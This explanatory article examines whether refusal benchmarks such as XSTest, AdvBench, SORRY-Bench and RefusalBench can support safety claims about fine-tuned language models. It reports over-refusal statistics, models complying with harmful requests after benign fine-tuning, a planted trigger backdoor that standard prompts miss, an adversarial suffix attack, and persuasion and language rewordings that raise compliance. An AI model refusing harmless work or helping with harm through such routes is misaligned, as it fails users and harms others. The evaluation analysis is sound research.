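# Whether the prompts in a refusal benchmark are adequate for a claim about a fine-tuned model's safety

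## Refusal tests and the safety claims they are meant to support

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests, with a rule for grading whether a language model declined each one or helped with it. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like malware, weapon instructions or harassment, and a refusal benchmark is a common way to check that the training worked. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen such sets. Some cover a single field, such as medicine, but most cover several kinds of harm.

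Researchers then use the results to support a safety claim about the model, for example that it is safe or that further training did not make it less safe. A set of prompts may be adequate for one claim and far from adequate for another, so a reader has to judge the prompts and the claim together.

### How a refusal test runs

The tester sends each prompt to the model and records the answer. A judge, which can be a person or a model, then grades the answer as a refusal, as help, or as harmful. One prompt in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) asks for reasons why pregnant women "should have their partners make decisions for them". Of the two small open models shown, Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to promote the idea, while DeepSeek-R1-7B began with "Certainly!" and listed supposed benefits such as emotional support. Al Hasan and Biswas count the first answer as a refusal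 and the second as unsafe compliance. They use a separate label for answers that engage with a prompt without doing harm.

The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests the model helps with, and the refusal rate is the share it declines. A model that helps with 20 of 400 requests has a compliance rate of 5%. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) calls much the same quantity the "attack success rate". Each answer scores 1 if the judge finds it unsafe and 0 if not, and the rate is the average score over all the prompts.

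The measured refusal rate depends on the judge as well as on the model. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) graded the same answers by hand, by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and with OpenAI's GPT-4. The phrase search counted a helpful answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the human graders found full refusals in 97.5% of the answers to unsafe prompts, while GPT-4 found them in 72.5%. The models ranked the same under all three methods, so a poor judge distorts a comparison less than a stated rate, though a comparison still needs the same judge throughout. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union,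 recommends checking any automated judge against human grades on a representative sample.

### Why a model that refuses everything passes

A benchmark that contains only harmful requests cannot distinguish a careful model from one that refuses every request. A model that always refuses gets the best possible score, a compliance rate of zero, but is useless. The milder and more common form of this fault is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one.

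Röttger and colleagues built their test set, XSTest, to catch this. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous on the surface, 25 in each of ten types. They include questions about where to buy a can of coke and how to gut a fish. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, most of which the team made by changing as few words as possible in a safe one. For example, killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes killing a person. A model does well only if it answers the safe prompts and declines the unsafe ones. The table gives the share of responses that the human graders judged to be full refusals. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message.

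| Model | Refused, of 250 safe prompts | Refused, of 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt ranks first in the right-hand column, but it also fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that set violent words in a harmless context such as a video game, and partly refused the other. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to single words like "killing". They include their 200 unsafe prompts mainly as a check on the safe ones, not as a full test of safety.

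Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers across 21 open models (r = −0.032), although the table might suggest that a safer model must refuse more harmless prompts. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. A tester therefore can't infer how a model treats harmless prompts from its refusal rate on harmful ones, and has to measure both.

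### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower task or data set, such as a company's support conversations or a collection of mathematics problems. The original model is the safety-trained chat model before fine-tuning. Ordinary task data contain no harmful requests for the model to refuse, so fine-tuning on them does not reward it for continuing to refuse.

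Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this a standard worry with *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the reported rate is the share of answers that scored 5. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% (from one prompt to 53) for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Deliberate sabotage had a much larger effect, with ten harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for less than 20 cents.

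Later studies have also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on school mathematics, though a smaller loss than harmful data caused. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the effect in models that take sound as input. Much of this evidence comes from small open models, so the size of the drop in any other model has to be measured. Companies that sell fine-tuning do test for it. Microsoft evaluates a customer's fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it, and OpenAI's developer documentation, *Safety checks*, lists all fine-tuned models among those the company checks.

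A fine-tuned model can also have a low compliance rate because it has lost some of its competence, which can make it look safer on a test that contains only harmful requests. Qi and colleagues noticed that more passes over the training data did not always raise the harmfulness rate further, probably because overfitting had made the models worse at answering harmful requests. Results on ordinary tasks help to rule out such a loss of competence.

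### Four claims of rising strength

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of one safety benchmark, holds that a score supports a claim about a model only if there is a warrant, a reason to think the score bears on the claim. Claims that assert more need a stronger warrant.

The claim "the model refused these prompts" reports what happened in a test. Supporting it requires the prompts, the answers, a trustworthy judge and the test settings, since Röttger and colleagues found cases where a tiny change to a prompt's wording turned a refusal into help or the reverse. An author who makes only this claim can use almost any set of prompts.

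The claim that a model "refuses requests of this kind" covers prompts that nobody has tried. Anyone who makes it has to define the kind and show that the tested prompts are a fair sample of it, in different wordings and in sufficient number. Röttger and colleagues describe their own test as having negative predictive power, meaning that failure demonstrates a particular weakness but success need not show a general strength. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary refusals and harmful examples, with the same three nonsense words at the end of every harmful example. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the usual 330 prompts, close to that of the original model, but 63.3% when the researchers added the three words to each prompt. They had planted this weakness, and an honest developer would not expect to find it, but the usual prompts gave almost no sign of it.

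The claim "fine-tuning did not lower the model's refusals" is a comparison, so it needs a result for the original model under the same conditions. Qi and colleagues gave both versions the same system prompt for this reason. The test also has to be large enough to detect a drop that would matter, because a small test can find no difference when there is one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that detecting a difference between two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. A single fine-tuned model may not be typical either, since the outcome can change with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or in the sampling of answers. The claim is also only relative. Mistral 7B without a system prompt complied with most of XSTest's unsafe prompts, and a fine-tuned version that did the same would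 satisfy the claim and still be unsafe, so the original model's own refusal rate belongs next to the comparison.

A claim that a model is safe to deploy covers requests that users have not yet made. Kaur shows that a perfect score on prompts from one source places no upper limit on the harm rate among prompts from another, unless there is a further reason to link the two. The model could fail on a type of request that is very rare in the test but very common in use. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot that a developer has fine-tuned for teaching high-school students and that, without anyone noticing, no longer refuses some requests it used to refuse. To call it safe, the developer would need to know what students ask, including questions unrelated to school. The developer would also need evidence about over-refusal and about harms that a refusal would not prevent, such as a wrong answer to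 an innocent medical question. A refusal benchmark can be part of the case for safety, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cautions against treating benchmark results alone as assurance of safety in policy decisions.

### Three questions about a prompt set

Once a reviewer has established exactly what is being claimed, they can examine the prompts. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals mainly with capability tests and does not cover refusal testing, but its advice on choosing test items applies to refusal tests with little change. That advice can be summarized as three questions.

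Coverage is how far the prompts include the harms, risk levels, wordings and formats that the safety claim covers. Gaps matter more after fine-tuning because fine-tuning weakens safety unevenly. Qi and colleagues saw some of their 11 categories weaken more than others, and a set without the categories that weakened most would have shown a smaller drop. Repeating the test does not help, since a benchmark can produce the same score each time while omitting the same harms. An author with a narrow set can add prompts or narrow the claim, for example by limiting it to medical requests if all the prompts are medical.

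*Is the set large and varied enough?* A small set of prompts gives a wide confidence interval, the range of underlying failure rates compatible with the observed result at a stated level, usually 95%. Even if a model fails none of the prompts in a small set, it could still fail a fair number of others. The prompt count can also mislead if the set contains many near-duplicates, prompts so alike in wording and purpose that they test almost the same thing. A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it, so that it no longer distinguishes between models. If the original and fine-tuned models both refuse everything in a saturated set, that may be because the prompts are easy, and fine-tuning could still have weakened refusals of harder requests.

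*Is the set independent of training?* Held-out prompts are test prompts that the developers have kept apart from everything used to train, tune or select the model. Leakage occurs when test prompts, or close variants of them, influence training or model selection and make the model look safer than it is. The risk is greatest when developers try to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues mixed 500 safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, into the Alpaca data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. If such examples closely resemble the test prompts, some of the gain may not extend to other harmful requests. Leakage can also occur without any test prompt entering the training data. A team that fine-tunes twenty versions of a model and publishes the one with the lowest compliance rate on a benchmark has used that benchmark to choose the model,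 and needs fresh prompts to measure how well it refuses.

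## Near-duplicate prompts and overt wording in AdvBench

AdvBench, one of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, compared with the 330 that Qi and colleagues wrote. Many of the prompts are close variants of one another, so the set contains fewer than 520 distinct requests. Many also state their harmful purpose so openly that a model can easily recognise that it should refuse them.

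### From attack test to refusal test

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AdvBench to measure an attack that appends a string of characters to a harmful request. A search program adjusts the string until the model tends to begin its answer by agreeing. To show that one string could work on many requests, they assembled 500 harmful instructions, along with 500 harmful sentences for a separate experiment. The file now in circulation has 520 instructions. A language model generated the instructions from a small number of written examples, which helps to explain why so many sound alike.

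An attack test works best with prompts that models refuse when there is no attack, because nearly all the compliance can then be attributed to the attack. Zou and colleagues chose requests that most safety-trained models decline if asked directly, and they checked this on 388 of the instructions. Without the attack, GPT-4 complied with 8%, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and Google's PaLM-2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude with none. When the team tried several attack strings on each request and counted any success, GPT-3.5's rate rose to 86.6%. In a refusal test, the low compliance rates without the attack mean that the prompts were already easy for leading models in 2023.

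Researchers soon began to use the prompts without the attack. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which turns the EU's AI Act into technical tests, includes AdvBench prompts in its check for toxic output. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained small models on text with added moral reflections and sent them the AdvBench requests directly, as one of eight tests of robustness. They counted a request as a failure if any of five sampled answers was harmful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, used all 520 prompts to measure how far fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened a model's refusals. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the set as 520 "distinct" behaviours with a "standardized and diverse distribution".

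### How much of the set repeats itself

The prompts do not fit that description well. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported within months of AdvBench's release that 24 of the 520 prompts mention a bomb, nearly all of them asking how to make one. Another 19 mention insider trading and 17 mention a government database. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) followed earlier papers in testing on only 50 distinct requests because of the repetition. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that many existing sets contained duplicated entries or requests that no model could fulfil. They compiled a set of 100 unique requests, 18 of which came from AdvBench.

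Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the repetition by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the similarity of every pair of prompts on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt met a given threshold. Over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were duplicated at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were duplicated at 0.99, where the two texts are almost exact copies.

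No agreed threshold separates duplicates from prompts that merely share a topic, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same check on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions. They drew random samples of the same size as each safety set, because a prompt in a larger set is more likely to have a close match. They also examined HarmBench, another popular set of harmful requests, using its 200 standard prompts.

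| Set | Unique at a threshold of 0.85 | Threshold at which 85% are unique |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 520 prompts | about 11% | 0.99 |
| GSM8K, 520 questions | nearly 94% | 0.85 |
| HarmBench, 200 prompts | 84% | 0.90 |
| GSM8K, 200 questions | 96.5% | 0.80 |

The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. AdvBench prompts are mostly single sentences that open with the same few words, such as "Write a tutorial on how to". A GSM8K question is usually a short story with its own names and numbers, so two questions can look different even when they test the same arithmetic.

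The 11% figure is also easy to misread, because it excludes every prompt that has a close partner, including the one from each group that a tester would want to keep. Golchin and Wetter instead kept one prompt from each group of duplicates, using a stricter threshold of 0.9, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and all 200 of HarmBench's. By this measure, AdvBench contains perhaps 200 different requests, or about 40% of its total rather than 11%.

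Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and so gains if customers distrust free public data sets. But the duplication result does not depend much on trusting them, because anyone can repeat the calculation with the public prompts and embedding model, and the hand count from 2023 supports the same conclusion.

Some common ways of cleaning the data miss near-duplicates. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) describes removing exact copies before drawing 250 AdvBench requests, but this step keeps two requests for the same tutorial if their wording differs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) pools AdvBench with prompts from four other benchmarks and removes those that appear in more than one, which eliminated only 27 of 1,973 prompts.

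### What 520 related prompts are worth

Repetition matters because a confidence interval calculated from 520 prompts normally assumes 520 independent results. If a model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, it will probably refuse the next, so the second answer adds little information. Repetition therefore lowers the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise result.

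Suppose a set has n prompts in groups of m. Each answer scores 1 for help and 0 for refusal, and every score has variance v. Two scores from the same group have correlation r, and scores from different groups are independent.

The variance of a group's total score is the sum of its m variances plus a covariance of rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of prompts:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv(1 + (m − 1)r)

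There are n/m groups, so the total score for the whole set has a variance of nv(1 + (m − 1)r). The compliance rate is that total divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the compliance rate is therefore:

v(1 + (m − 1)r) / n

With N independent prompts it would be v/N. The two are equal when:

N = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 520 prompts in groups of 5 with r = 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, and the effective sample size is about 124. The confidence interval is roughly twice as wide as it would be for 520 independent prompts, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The effective sample size would be 520 if r were 0 and 104, or one per group, if r were 1.

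Survey researchers have long used this correction, and *GYROval* (2026) credits the divisor, known as the design effect, to the statistician Leslie Kish. Kaur applies it to safety benchmarks and shows that even a weak correlation substantially reduces the effective number of prompts when groups are large. With groups of 10 and r = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, which would reduce 520 prompts to about 274. A correlation of 0.8 among the 24 bomb prompts would make them worth about 1.2 independent prompts.

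These correlations are illustrative, because Golchin and Wetter measured how similar the prompts are, not how similarly models respond to them. They argue that one answer from each group of duplicates is enough to judge a model on that request, which assumes that r is 1. The true figure may be lower. Röttger and colleagues found that a tiny change of wording can get a model to help with a request it had refused, and a fine-tuned model with weakened refusals might well decline one version of a request and answer another. Testing several versions would then show this inconsistency, which a single prompt would miss.

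A tester who has grouped the prompts can often avoid guessing r. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for a clustered standard error, which estimates the uncertainty from how much the scores within each group vary together. But the method fails when a model refuses every prompt, which is common on AdvBench. All the scores are then zero, so the data contain no information about r and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The cautious choice is to assume that r is 1 and count groups instead of prompts, which gives about 207 groups for AdvBench at the 0.9 threshold. Kaur also warns that the effective sample size is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping explicitly when a tester needs an exact bound.

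Repetition also gives some harms more weight than others. If fine-tuning made a model answer all 24 bomb prompts, its compliance rate would rise by 4.6 percentage points. Answering an equally dangerous request that appears only once would raise the rate by 0.2 points. Keeping one prompt from each group of near-duplicates reduces this imbalance, although it does not balance the categories of harm.

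### Prompts that announce their own harm

The other objection to AdvBench is that its prompts state harmful intent too openly. Golchin and Wetter counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. They found an unusual number that signal harm by themselves, such as "commit identity theft", and others that do so in context, such as "without getting caught". They think a person with a harmful purpose would rarely describe it so plainly, since doing so invites a refusal.

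If that is right, a model with a high refusal rate on AdvBench may recognise that the requests would lead to harm, or it may have learned to refuse when certain words appear. Readers cannot tell which from the refusal rate alone. Llama 2 refused harmless prompts in XSTest because of the words they contained. Kaur calls refusing particular formulations "behavioural safety" and tending to avoid the harm however someone phrases the request "structural safety". When Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench requests, refusals fell sharply across the ten models they tested.

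The part of the argument about real users is weaker because Golchin and Wetter support it with general research on how attackers behave, not with records of what people have asked chatbots. Kaur notes that no large public collection of real adversarial requests appears to exist, so nobody outside the companies can easily check how often such users ask bluntly. Some people probably ask for harmful help in plain words, on impulse or because they don't expect a refusal. A model that helps them has a serious fault that AdvBench can detect.

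### What passing and failing are worth

AdvBench is an easy test for a model whose refusals are intact, so failing it is more informative than passing it. Suppose that 98% of models with sound refusals pass, and that 80% of models with weakened refusals also pass because the prompts are so overt. A sound model is then only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a weakened one (98/80), so a pass should hardly change a reviewer's mind. A weakened model, however, is ten times as likely to fail as a sound one (20/2). The percentages are invented, but the same imbalance arises whenever nearly all sound models pass and most weakened ones do too.

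Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that AdvBench behaves this way after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three small open models on several data sets and had a language model score the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B after four of the training runs. SORRY-Bench is a set of harmful requests balanced across categories, and AOA is a data set from earlier research.

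| Fine-tuning data | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, cleaned | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| 100 Alpaca examples known to weaken safety | 1.59 | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| AOA | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.38 |
| Openly harmful requests and answers | 4.64 | 3.46 | 3.80 |

After training on AOA, the model had the best possible AdvBench score, but its answers on the other two benchmarks were noticeably more harmful. Across all three models, AdvBench gave the lowest harmfulness score of the three benchmarks in all nine runs on the data sets in the first three rows, and the highest in all three runs on openly harmful data. Because these scores were measured after fine-tuning, part of the gap between benchmarks may already have existed in the original models. Even so, a reviewer who saw only the AdvBench column could have concluded that the AOA run did no harm, though they would easily have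 spotted the run on openly harmful data.

AdvBench has a similar limit when testers use it to compare models. On the 207 deduplicated prompts in their original wording, five of Golchin and Wetter's ten models helped with two prompts or fewer, too few to rank those models against each other. The test can still pick out a weak model. Grok 4, run without its reasoning mode, helped with 17.9% of the prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B with 10.1%. Newer sets can be similarly easy to refuse because of how their prompts are selected. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) took about a tenth of its 313 prompts from AdvBench and kept only requests that the latest models from major providers already refused.

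How much a failure counts also depends on the total number of failures and the harm rate the tester is worried about. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, on a test of 520 independent prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a result with no failures favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a single failure favours the higher rate by 1.5 to 1.

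The clean result is the stronger evidence when the higher of the two rates is above about 0.13%. This threshold rises as the sample shrinks, to roughly 0.6% for an effective sample of 124. A clean AdvBench result can therefore be good evidence that a model rarely complies with prompts like AdvBench's. It is weak evidence about less obvious requests, because Kaur's calculation applies only to the kind of prompt in the test.

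AdvBench is most useful as an early screen for a fine-tuned model. If the original model refused nearly everything and the fine-tuned one helps with 10% of the prompts, the developer has found a serious loss of refusals without needing a subtler test. If the fine-tuned model also refuses nearly everything, the developer can report that it still declines blunt requests for the harms in the set, but needs harder and more varied prompts to claim more.

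## Harm categories and levels of risk in SORRY-Bench and RefusalBench

AdvBench's prompts have no category labels, so its score does not show which kinds of harmful requests a model refuses. SORRY-Bench sorts harmful requests into 44 topics, with ten prompts for each. RefusalBench covers only biology, but its requests vary in how dangerous their subjects are. A reviewer can check a prompt set's coverage both by topic and by level of danger.

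### Building SORRY-Bench

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2025) began *SORRY-Bench* by examining earlier benchmarks. They pooled 3,656 prompts from ten of them, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and had GPT-4 assign each prompt to one of 44 topics. An even spread would have put about 83 prompts in each topic, but system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes had disproportionately many, while self-harm, crimes against animals and violations of personal privacy had few. Fraud prompts outnumbered self-harm prompts by more than three to one. The counts are approximate because GPT-4 did the sorting, but sorting errors probably do not explain so large a gap.

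Xie and colleagues made their own list of topics by taking the categories of the earlier benchmarks and splitting up vague ones such as "illegal activities". Four of them read the prompts that GPT-4 could not assign to a category, and kept adding or dividing categories until all four agreed that the list was complete. The final list has four groups.

| Group | Categories | Prompts | Examples of categories |
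|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5 | 50 | Insults, threats, defamation |
| Help with crimes or civil wrongs | 19 | 190 | Self-harm, fraud, malware, terrorism |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | 150 | Fake news, adult content, promoting a religion |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 50 | Medical, legal and financial advice |

The version that Xie, Qi and colleagues released in 2024 had 450 prompts and a 45th category, impersonation. The *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) says this category was dropped because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied with the requests. The ambiguity is a good reason, but the high compliance is a weaker one, because removing categories that models fail makes every model look safer.

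Nine people then chose or wrote ten prompts for each category. They could reuse earlier prompts, but only 26 of the final 440 are identical to one in the ten older sets. Each prompt had to express a clear harmful intention, so that a model could not comply safely. Each is phrased as a command rather than a question. These rules make the answers easier to grade, but they leave out most requests whose purpose is unclear.

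To test the effect of wording, the team rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, which produced another 8,800 prompts. The rewrites use six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four codes or ciphers and five languages other than English. The table gives compliance rates for four of the eight models the team tested on these prompts. "Expert endorsement" is a persuasion technique that cites experts in support of the request.

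| Model | Original prompts | Technical terms | Expert endorsement | Morse code | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 49% | 90% | 10% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 32% | 49% | 1% | 55% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 35% | 79% | 0% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 67% | 83% | 87% | 2% | 18% |

Gemma-7B had the lowest rate of the four on the original prompts and the highest in Tamil, so its English result does not support a claim about its safety for Tamil speakers. Most models could not follow the requests in Morse code and produced nonsense, which the grading rule counts as a refusal, so their low rates there are not a sign of caution. Mistral's rate in Tamil is low for a similar reason, because it struggles with the language.

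### The human labels behind the judge

An answer counts as help if it contains substantial content that directly serves the request, even when it opens with an apology or a warning. Six of the researchers applied this rule by hand to 7,040 answers, 16 for each of the 440 prompts. Half of the answers were to the original prompts and half to the rewritten ones. (The 2024 version of the benchmark had 7,200 answers, for 450 prompts.) When all six graded the same 100 answers, they agreed almost perfectly.

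The team used 2,640 of the labelled answers to train small models as judges and the other 4,400 to check them. They measured agreement with the human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.81, slightly above GPT-4o at 0.79 and far above a search for stock phrases at 0.37. It graded the whole set in about 11 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for GPT-4o, and the team adopted it as the benchmark's judge.

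The answers used to train and check the judge came from the same 440 prompts, so the figure of 0.81 may not hold for prompts that a developer adds. In the check, the judge also counted about 9% of refusals as compliance, and at that rate a model that refused everything would appear to comply with about 9% of the requests. Claude 2.1 scored only 5.2%, so the judge must be more accurate on some models' refusals than on others'. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore reflect how they phrase their refusals.

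### How refusals differ by category

Xie and colleagues ran the original prompts on 56 models. Overall compliance rates ranged from 5.2% for Claude 2.1 to more than 90% for one version of Mistral-7B. Compliance varied nearly as much by category, averaging 9% to 11% for requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, and 74% to 80% for requests for legal advice or for text promoting a religion or an ethical belief. Each category's average covers 560 answers, so it describes the 56 models well, but it depends on the same ten prompts.

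A high compliance rate in some categories reflects a company's policy more than a failure of training. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the prompts, while a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 11%, even though OpenAI had put more work into GPT-4o's safety. Xie and colleagues attribute the higher rate to OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, which allow discussion of adult topics and general information on medical or legal matters. Someone who saw only the two overall rates would probably conclude that OpenAI's safety training had got worse.

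Claude 2.1 complied with 23 prompts (5.2%). It refused all or nearly all of the 240 prompts about hate speech and crime, so almost all of the prompts it complied with were in the two groups where companies disagree about what a model should refuse.

Models' rates for medical advice and legal advice were unusually poor predictors of their rates in other categories, with correlations below 0.5. A good overall score is therefore poor evidence of how a model handles medical questions, which matters to anyone fine-tuning a medical assistant.

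The Stanford AIMS Lab's database of AI tests lists the 450-prompt version of *SORRY-Bench* as saturated. In the data for that entry, 8 of the 31 models received the same grade on every prompt. However, those data include only the hand-graded answers, about 230 per model, and the full results vary much more.

### What balance buys and what it costs

An overall compliance rate is a weighted average of the rates in the categories:

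C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Here c is the compliance rate in a category and w is that category's share of the prompts. If fraud makes up 15% of the prompts and self-harm 5%, going from full refusal to full compliance raises C by 15 points for fraud and 5 points for self-harm. In SORRY-Bench every category has a weight of 1/44, so no single category can dominate the average.

Equal weighting also means that each category has little effect on C. If fine-tuning removed all of a model's refusals on self-harm and changed nothing else, C would rise by only 2.3 points, which a reader could dismiss as noise. Readers would notice the change only if the developer reported the categories separately. But each category has only ten prompts, so a single answer moves its rate by ten points, and a model that refuses all ten could still have an underlying compliance rate of up to about 30%. With 44 categories,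 a few will probably also appear to improve or worsen by chance. The four groups have 50 to 190 prompts each, so they support firmer statements than the individual categories.

Equal weighting is also a value judgement. It gives promoting a religion the same weight as terrorism, and the two groups of disputed topics supply 45% of the prompts. A model that helps with 110 of the 440 requests, all on disputed topics, has the same 25% compliance rate as one that helps with 110 requests involving only hate speech and crime. The dataset card advises developers to select the categories that matter under their own policy. That is sensible if they choose before they see the results, since a developer who chooses afterwards can leave out the categories the model failed.

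### One task at three levels of risk

SORRY-Bench does not rate severity within a category, a limitation many other tests share. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 tests of models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and found that only two explicitly weighted harms by severity.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, made the level of risk the main variable. (A 2025 benchmark with the same name deals with question answering from documents and is unrelated.) Their 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. All three prompts in a group request the same kind of protein-design work, such as designing a molecule that binds to a target, and the target determines the level of risk:

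- *Benign*: a human protein with no biosecurity warning attached.
- *Borderline*: a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on a World Health Organization priority list.
- *Dual-use*: a toxin, or a protein from an organism under the strictest US controls or at the highest containment level. Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm.

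In SORRY-Bench, a request about fraud differs from a request for legal advice in almost every respect, so it is hard to tell why a model refuses one and not the other. RefusalBench removes most of these differences by matching prompts across risk levels. The wording within a matched group still varies slightly, but prompt lengths do not differ significantly between levels. If a model refuses the dual-use version of a task and performs the benign one, the reason is probably the target.

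All 141 prompts have a plausible research purpose. The team therefore wrote 15 more that any well-trained model should refuse, but has not published them. These prompts openly seek to make something more harmful and have no defensive or medical purpose. The team ran 19 models five times on every prompt and counted both direct refusals and deflections as refusals. The table shows the refusal rates for seven of the models.

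| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | J | The 15 should-refuse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 100% |
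| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

### Why the plain refusal rate misranks models

The column headed J gives Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here, J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign prompt, and 0 if it refuses both kinds at the same rate.

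Write b, m and d for the refusal rates on benign, borderline and dual-use prompts. The three levels have equal numbers of prompts, so the overall refusal rate R and Youden's J are:

R = (b + m + d) / 3

J = d − b

If a model starts to refuse an additional 30% of the benign prompts, its plain refusal rate, R, rises by 10 points while J falls by 0.30. A model can therefore score higher on R by refusing harmless requests. Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate of the 19 models but hardly distinguishes between the levels of risk. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J.

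The same thing happened between two versions of Claude. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Twenty-one of those 23 prompts were benign and two were borderline. The refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, even though Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt.

If a model behaved like Opus 4.7 before fine-tuning and like Opus 4.6 afterward, its refusal rate would fall by 16 points. Nearly all of that drop would come from harmless requests that the model no longer refused, but the overall rate alone would make it look like a serious loss of safety. A developer who reports the three risk levels separately can distinguish a drop like this from a real loss of safety.

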